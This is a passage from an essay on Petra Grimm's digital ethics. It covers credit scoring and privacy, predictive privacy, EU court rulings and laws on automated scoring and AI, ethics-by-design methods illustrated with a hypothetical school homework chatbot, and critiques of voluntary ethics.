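A right to stay silent at no cost is hard to guarantee in lending, even when lenders have no bad intentions. Suppose half of all applicants default 2 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent, for an average of 6. If disclosure earns a better rate, the safer applicants will disclose. Those who stay silent will then default at close to 10 per cent, and a lender that keeps treating them as average will lose money. It will raise their rate, and anyone who stayed silent only because they value privacy will pay for a risk they do not pose. To prevent this, the law would have to stop lenders from rewarding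 disclosure as well as from punishing silence, and the safer borrowers would then pay more.

The conflict is smaller if the right covers only what Grimm mentions, which is what people reveal about themselves online. A bank can ask for a payslip and a list of existing debts without reading anyone's posts, and these are more relevant to repayment than Anna's browsing. An applicant who withholds the payslip may not get the loan, but having to give a lender information relevant to the loan is very different from having to live in public.

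More data might help people without a payslip or credit record get a loan. ZestFinance belongs to a part of the industry that lends to people whom conventional checks would reject, and whose motto is "All data is credit data". In an essay for *KI als Laboratorium?* (2020), by Ammon, Beck and colleagues, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff accuses such firms of exploiting people who have no way out, charging them annual interest rates that often exceed 300 per cent. It is doubtful whether the extra data help borrowers at those rates.

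### Other people's data

Mühlhoff's main argument in the essay is a stronger challenge to Grimm's position than any objection a lender might raise. Both of her rights concern what a person reveals, and he argues that this matters less and less. A company can train a predictive model on people for whom it has both harmless-looking data, such as "likes" or browser histories, and sensitive data, such as an illness. A few thousand people are often enough. The model can then estimate whether other people have the illness from their harmless-looking data alone. Mühlhoff cites medical researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, who predicted conditions including depression, diabetes and high blood pressure from Facebook data.

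So a company might estimate Max's blood pressure even if he had never worn a fitness tracker, using data from people who had. It would still need some data about Max himself, but almost everyone leaves some. Mühlhoff concludes that privacy has to cover estimated information too, and he calls this "predictive privacy". On his definition, a company violates a person's privacy when it estimates something sensitive about them by comparing them with many others, without their knowledge and against their will, whether or not the estimate is accurate. He points out that many such models are statistically invalid and that companies use them anyway.

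Grimm's idea of narrative identity applies quite well here, because an estimate of Max's health is a story that others have written about him, and it can harm him whether or not he supplied the material. Her second right is less useful in this case, since even if Max reveals very little and isn't penalized for withholding the rest, the company may still refuse him insurance because it could estimate his health from what he did reveal.

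In her ethics in the digital, Grimm lists what users owe to themselves and to each other in conversation. Mühlhoff thinks they also owe something to strangers, because people who feel they have "nothing to hide" supply the data that companies use to pick out those who deviate from the norm. But acting on this duty alone achieves little, since a minority of willing users is enough to train a model, and a careful user who withdraws changes nothing for anyone else. This gives Grimm another argument that media literacy is not enough. It is a better argument than the missing button, because it would hold even if every company offered every privacy setting.

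### Scoring law since 2023

Grimm writes that scoring people on their online behaviour, as the American lenders do, would be illegal in Germany. Krämer broadly agrees in the guide, with some exceptions. Agencies may use official notices, such as the register of debtors, and material that people have obviously published themselves, such as an advertisement for their business, but not posts meant for a limited circle.

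Until recently, it was an open question whether a credit agency makes decisions at all. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and significantly affects them, unless a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards permits it, or they have explicitly consented. In the case before the court, a bank had refused a loan after receiving information from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA would not tell the applicant which data it had weighed or how, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It argued that it only calculated a number and that the bank made the decision.

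The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the argument on 7 December 2023. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant could be left without an explanation, since the bank does not know how the score was calculated and the agency would not have to say. The test depends on how lenders use the score, and Grimm's talk of stories also proved most accurate about that use. The ruling does not cover a bank that treats the score as one consideration among several, and an applicant can hardly tell whether a bank does so.

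In February 2025 the court went further in an Austrian case, in which a mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that people in this position can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the material to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. Anna could use this right to discover that the debt advice websites had counted against her, and then explain about her brother, though she still would not control the story told about her.

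Legislation has come closer to Grimm's second right. A German bill of 2024 would have banned the use of names, addresses and social network data in scores, but it lapsed when parliament's term ended early. The EU's revised consumer credit directive, whose rules member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to assess applicants by their income, expenses and other financial circumstances. Lenders may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health information. Applicants can ask for a human review of an automated assessment. The EU's AI Act also classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. For consumer loans, a person who stays off Instagram now has most of the protection Grimm asked for, but the directive does not cover insurance premiums, her other example.

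These rules all start from a decision about one person. Anna can ask which of her data counted, object, and demand that a person review her case. She has no comparable say over the records of earlier borrowers from which the software learned to identify bad risks, and those borrowers had no say over the software's use against her.

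## Generative AI: values in design, law and schools, 2021–2026

Anna can use her rights against the lender only after its software has assessed her. Long before that, other people chose the software's training data, its purpose and what applicants can see. Much of Grimm's later work concerns these choices. Its main idea is ethics by design, which means building ethical values into a technology during its development and checking the result.

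In *Ethics by Design*, Mönig, Grimm and colleagues (2025) place the concept among similar approaches. Ann Cavoukian, data protection commissioner of Ontario, Canada, published principles of "privacy by design" in the 1990s, and the American researcher Batya Friedman developed "value sensitive design" in the same decade. The report has twelve authors. Julia Maria Mönig wrote the first part, on the concept and its critics, and Grimm alone wrote the second, on practice and its limits.

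Grimm takes her argument for the approach from van den Hoven. He observes that people now affect each other mostly through technology that strangers designed, so it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He concludes that ethicists should examine the designers and the options they give users. In 2018 Grimm called for a new concept of responsibility for big data but did not provide one. Van den Hoven's argument supplies part of it, because designers can still change a product when someone objects, whereas users can usually only accept or reject the finished version.

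### From a list of values to a product

Grimm, in *Was ist was?* ("What Is What?"), a talk on social media, asks developers to make room for ethical questions before they build anything, to anticipate consequences, and to evaluate the product and readjust it where necessary. They should consider values from the standpoint of the people affected. How much each value counts is a matter for negotiation, which starts from existing guidelines, the law and a view of what human beings are. In *Ethics by Design* she turns this into five phases:

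1. Screening: the team finds out which values matter for the product, what the law requires and where values conflict.
2. Awareness: team members work through the findings, often in the form of stories, to see the product from other people's positions.
3. Design: they play through possible uses and settle the criteria for a good design.
4. Evaluation: they assess the risks and, if necessary, develop alternatives.
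5. Optimisation: they put the results into a detailed design and test prototypes.

What the team learns in one phase can send it back to an earlier one.

Grimm offers ten values as a starting point, among them human dignity, justice, health and sustainability. Under privacy, she includes the option of using digital services without personalisation. Under autonomy, she writes that people should be able to switch between products, and that AI should neither manipulate them nor judge them morally. This continues a condition she added to Roessler's definition of autonomy in 2018, that technological systems must not impose reasons and wishes on a person.

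In her talk on social media, Grimm also clarifies her view of nudging, which her story of the espresso machine left open. She says ethics by design should counter both nudging and "dark patterns", design tricks that push users towards choices that serve the company. She objects to design that keeps people on a platform so that it can collect more data. She asks companies to let users decide how long they stay, and to document what they do against dependence, especially among children. These objections don't rule out the protective default settings she supported in 2015, because those settings benefit the user.

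*Start up with Ethics* (Grimm, Keber and Müller, 2021) is a 60-page workbook with nine worksheets that founders of small companies can use on their own, since they rarely have an ethicist to ask. The researchers first asked 18 start-ups, including games studios and makers of health apps, to tell the story of their founding and discuss where ethical decisions had come up. In workshops, small groups then invented a "nanny app" and worked through the views of everyone it would affect. In the resulting six-step method, a team writes down its core story, works out its values, describes its vision, maps the people and institutions around it, checks its actions against its values, and keeps doing so for as long as the product exists.

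Grimm recommends all this to founders partly as good business. In *Kompass für werteorientiertes Handeln*, a press release from BLM, the Bavarian media authority that funded the project, she says that value-based business models can give start-ups a unique selling point. This may persuade a founder who is short of money, but whether such a model sells depends on who the customers are. Parents would buy the nanny app, and some might pay extra to watch the nanny through a camera. Mapping the people around the company would at least remind the team to consider her.

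The Stuttgart institute built an online tool for researchers called ELSI-SAT. Applicants for research funding answer 57 questions about data protection and values, and the software gives the risks traffic-light ratings and produces a document to attach to the application. This gives applicants a reason to tailor their answers to get a green light. A second version, for health and care, focuses less on assessment and more on prompting researchers to think, which reduces that incentive but also gives funders less information for judging an application.

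### What generative AI changes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Roboter, KI-Systeme und Alltagswelt* ("Robots, AI Systems and Everyday Life"), by Grimm, Trost and Zöllner, describes the public debate that followed as almost breathless. Grimm's own talks are calmer, though she again frames the subject with Prometheus and Pandora. In *Generative KI aus Sicht der Digitalen Ethik* ("Generative AI from the Standpoint of Digital Ethics"), presented at a 2023 event on AI and schools, she sorted the risks by whether they affect individuals or society, and by whether they come from the system itself or from people who misuse it. The risks include false information, discrimination, fraud, violations of privacy and the loss of skills.

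For education, she named benefits as well as risks. The benefits were interactive learning, personal help at any hour, and access for disadvantaged learners. The risks were sham authorship, cultural bias, poor data protection and obstacles to critical thinking. She listed writing and language skills under both, as something AI can promote or prevent. That is plausible, since a pupil can ask a chatbot to criticise her draft or to write it for her, but teachers have to work out which she did.

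Grimm's earlier arguments about privacy apply to chatbots with little change, because a chatbot company receives what people type, often about their health or their friends, and can draw inferences from it. The loss of skills is a different problem, because it can happen without any loss of privacy. Suppose a pupil lets a language model write every essay, running it on her own laptop with no internet connection. Nobody observes her and no company stores her data, yet she may never learn to work out what she thinks. Roessler's argument about observers does not apply here, but her definition of autonomy does, because reasons that the pupil has merely copied are hardly her own. Autonomy may therefore need privacy, as Grimm has argued since 2012, and still be at risk when privacy is fully protected.

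Grimm (2024), in *Ethik der Künstlichen Intelligenz* ("Ethics of Artificial Intelligence"), seems to allow for this, since she lists the fear of losing autonomy and the fear of surveillance as separate stories about AI. She recommends a "golden digital middle way" that includes secure basic rights (among them autonomy and privacy), competition between providers, and AI that serves the common good. The rights are the useful part of this recommendation, as a teacher can get little guidance from a middle way until somebody has said which tasks a pupil should do unaided.

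Grimm also wants to counter the habit of treating AI as human. In her 2023 talk she said that people have consciousness, a conscience and autonomy, while AI processes and simulates emotions and only steers itself. She also called humans generalists and AI systems specialists. She left out this last contrast in a later talk, *Künstliche Intelligenz und ethische Verantwortung* ("Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Responsibility"), reasonably, since one chatbot can now do many different tasks. Her concern is partly practical, as with the talking doll, because a child who takes a machine for a friend will confide in it.

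### A chatbot for pupils

A concrete product makes the five phases easier to judge. The example that follows is an illustration and does not come from Grimm.

A company wants to sell schools a chatbot that helps 13-year-olds with their maths homework. In the screening phase, the team asks pupils, teachers and parents to describe a time when someone was stuck. Lena, a pupil, says she asks a chatbot late at night because she is ashamed to ask in class. Her teacher says he finds out who is lost only when he marks the test. The team had planned to show teachers every conversation. In the awareness phase, the developers realise that the teacher would like to remove the confidentiality that makes Lena use the product.

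In the design phase, the developers compare three versions of the chatbot, in which the teacher can see everything, nothing, or only the topics that give the class trouble. They choose the third, which includes a button for pupils who want to share a conversation. In the evaluation, they find that if only two pupils practise fractions one evening, the teacher can guess who they are, so the teacher's report omits any topic that fewer than eight pupils have worked on. The team also has to decide what happens if a pupil writes that she is hurting herself, and to tell pupils in advance. Finally, the developers test whether pupils can solve similar problems without the chatbot after six weeks. If the pupils can't, the developers return to the design phase and make the chatbot give hints before answers.

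The procedure has worked well so far, because it exposed a conflict the developers had overlooked, early enough for them to change the product. But suppose most parents say they want to read the conversations. The interviews would show that parents want this, but not that it is right. Grimm accepts this criticism, which she takes from the philosopher Glenn Parsons and her colleague Susanne Kuhnert, and concedes that research on ethics by design has not adequately explained how to combine what people say they value with what they ought to value. In Lena's case, Roessler's argument helps more than further interviews would. If her parents could read the conversations, Lena would ask different questions or none.

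Grimm discusses three other limits. The first is that values differ between cultures. She replies that some, such as those behind human rights, apply everywhere even though people put them into practice differently. The second is that ethical theories disagree, and she suggests laying out what each implies and letting the participants choose. This is risky when one participant is a company with a product to sell, since it may well choose the theory that permits the product. The third, which she considers the greatest obstacle, is personal relations, because a project can fail when its ethicists and engineers do not get on or do not listen to each other. She reports no comparison of products made with and without the procedure, so its effect on finished products is still unclear.

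Mönig's part of the report includes a sharper objection from the researchers Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who complained that approaches of this kind assume the system will be built in any case. Grimm's five phases are open to this complaint because they include alternative designs but no point at which the team considers abandoning the project. A chatbot that poses as a lonely pupil's best friend could pass through all five phases and still be built, with excellent privacy settings. Mönig wants "red lines" as an option within ethics by design. Adding them to the evaluation phase would be easy on paper but harder for a start-up that has already spent its investors' money.

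Other critics object that the approach itself threatens autonomy. The philosopher Luciano Floridi considers it paternalistic. Dirk Lanzerath and Aurélie Halsband, who edited the report for a German bioethics centre, warn in the foreword that users may passively follow the path a technology sets and stop making moral decisions. The chatbot that gives hints first does decide for Lena how she should learn. That is less troubling for a 13-year-old, whose school makes such decisions every day, than for an adult with an espresso machine. The editors ask developers to be open about the values they have built in, and an explanation on Lena's screen would meet that request.

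### A toothless tiger?

All of this is voluntary, and critics call digital ethics a toothless tiger. They point to the many company guidelines that carry no penalties. A 2020 inventory by the organisation AlgorithmWatch listed 167 ethics guidelines from companies and other organisations. Critics call it ethics washing when such commitments are used to look responsible or to ward off binding law. Keber answers them in his introduction to Brink, Grimm and colleagues' *Das Recht der Daten im Kontext der Digitalen Ethik* (2024).

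He concedes that the charge is partly right about companies, then turns to the ethics committees that advise governments. He finds that their results are often inconsistent because the committees understand technology and the relation of law to ethics differently, and that some work in private. He proposes common minimum rules, which he calls "Digital Ethics by Process", to limit how many members may have close ties to politics, the state or business and to require committees to document how they reach decisions. His model is Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which published its reasoning on online targeting along with its recommendations. He also doubts that committees should always seek consensus, since this may not suit deep ethical reflection.

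Keber's second proposal is to link ethics, law and technology more closely. Vague wording is a problem for law as well as for ethics. The General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to build data protection into their technology or risk fines, but Keber says many still did not know how to comply four years after the rule took effect. A procedure like Grimm's could help by turning a general duty into decisions about a particular product.

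Neither proposal makes ethics enforceable. Better committees can still only recommend, and rules about their membership don't penalize a company that ignores its own guidelines. But the critics also call digital ethics useless, and Keber has the better case on this point. He notes that parts of the debate on AI ethics have moved into legislation, and Mönig reports that the ethical principles of the EU's AI Act draw on the work of an expert group appointed by the European Commission. Voluntary ethics can thus prepare binding law as well as delay it. Mönig adds that voluntary ethics must not be used to weaken the rules once they exist.

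### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. Another covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to do so. Grimm's value of autonomy has no such threshold. If the maths chatbot flattered Lena into staying half an hour longer every evening, it would conflict with Grimm's list but might well be legal.

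The ban on social scoring is also narrower than her demand that AI should not judge people morally. It applies when someone rates people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in an unrelated context. A school would probably break the ban if it used maths conversations to decide who may go on a skiing trip, but a chatbot that only tells a pupil he is lazy would not.

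The Act bans systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It classifies as high-risk those that decide on admission, assess what pupils have learned or monitor tests for cheating. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks and allow for human oversight, duties that resemble Grimm's evaluation phase. Under the Act as adopted, these duties apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. They would probably not cover a chatbot that only helps with homework, so ethics by design is still needed for such products.

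### Advice to schools

In her talks, Grimm offers schools teaching materials more than rules. In 2023 she recommended the institute's "Ten Commandments of Digital Ethics", and in 2024 a set of worksheets on handling information and forming opinions. In the introduction to the handbook *Digitale Ethik* (2024), she and her colleagues argue for a kind of ethical literacy, the ability to recognise moral problems in digital life and act on them. They compare it to learning the alphabet.

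In her talk on AI and responsibility, Grimm makes AI literacy the overarching goal and ethics by design one of the steps towards it. The training she has in mind in the talk is for managers and employees, so this need not conflict with her 2024 view, which ranked design and law above teaching users. She quotes Article 4 of the AI Act, which as adopted requires companies and institutions that provide or use AI systems to ensure, as best they can, that their staff understand them. In a school, this means the teachers. The school should not buy a chatbot that nobody on its staff understands, but Lena has no duty to understand it herself.

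The Institut für Digitale Ethik, Grimm's institute in Stuttgart, devoted its 2025 conference to AI and education. Keber, by then Baden-Württemberg's data protection commissioner, spoke on what data protection and AI law require of education. Birgit Kimmel, who had worked on the 2015 school handbook, asked what tasks schools face now that young people use AI. Sébastien Elbracht, a student teacher, called for young people to have a say in AI education, which the first phase of ethics by design would give them. Grimm has since retired, and the programme of the institute's next conference lists her as professor emerita (Institut für Digitale Ethik, 2026). The programme included her farewell and her keynote on AI and digital *Mündigkeit*, the capacity to judge for oneself.

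On 11 June 2026 the Deutscher Ethikrat, Germany's national ethics council, published the opinion *Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung von Kindern und Jugendlichen in der digitalen Welt*. Its title gives three aims: protection, participation and empowerment. Grimm's work includes all three. In her list of values, she calls for special care with children's privacy and objects to digital systems that shut people out of social life, and her school materials are meant to empower. The aims can also conflict. If a school bans chatbots, it protects Lena's data, but she then can't get help at eleven at night, while a classmate whose parents can pay for a tutor can.
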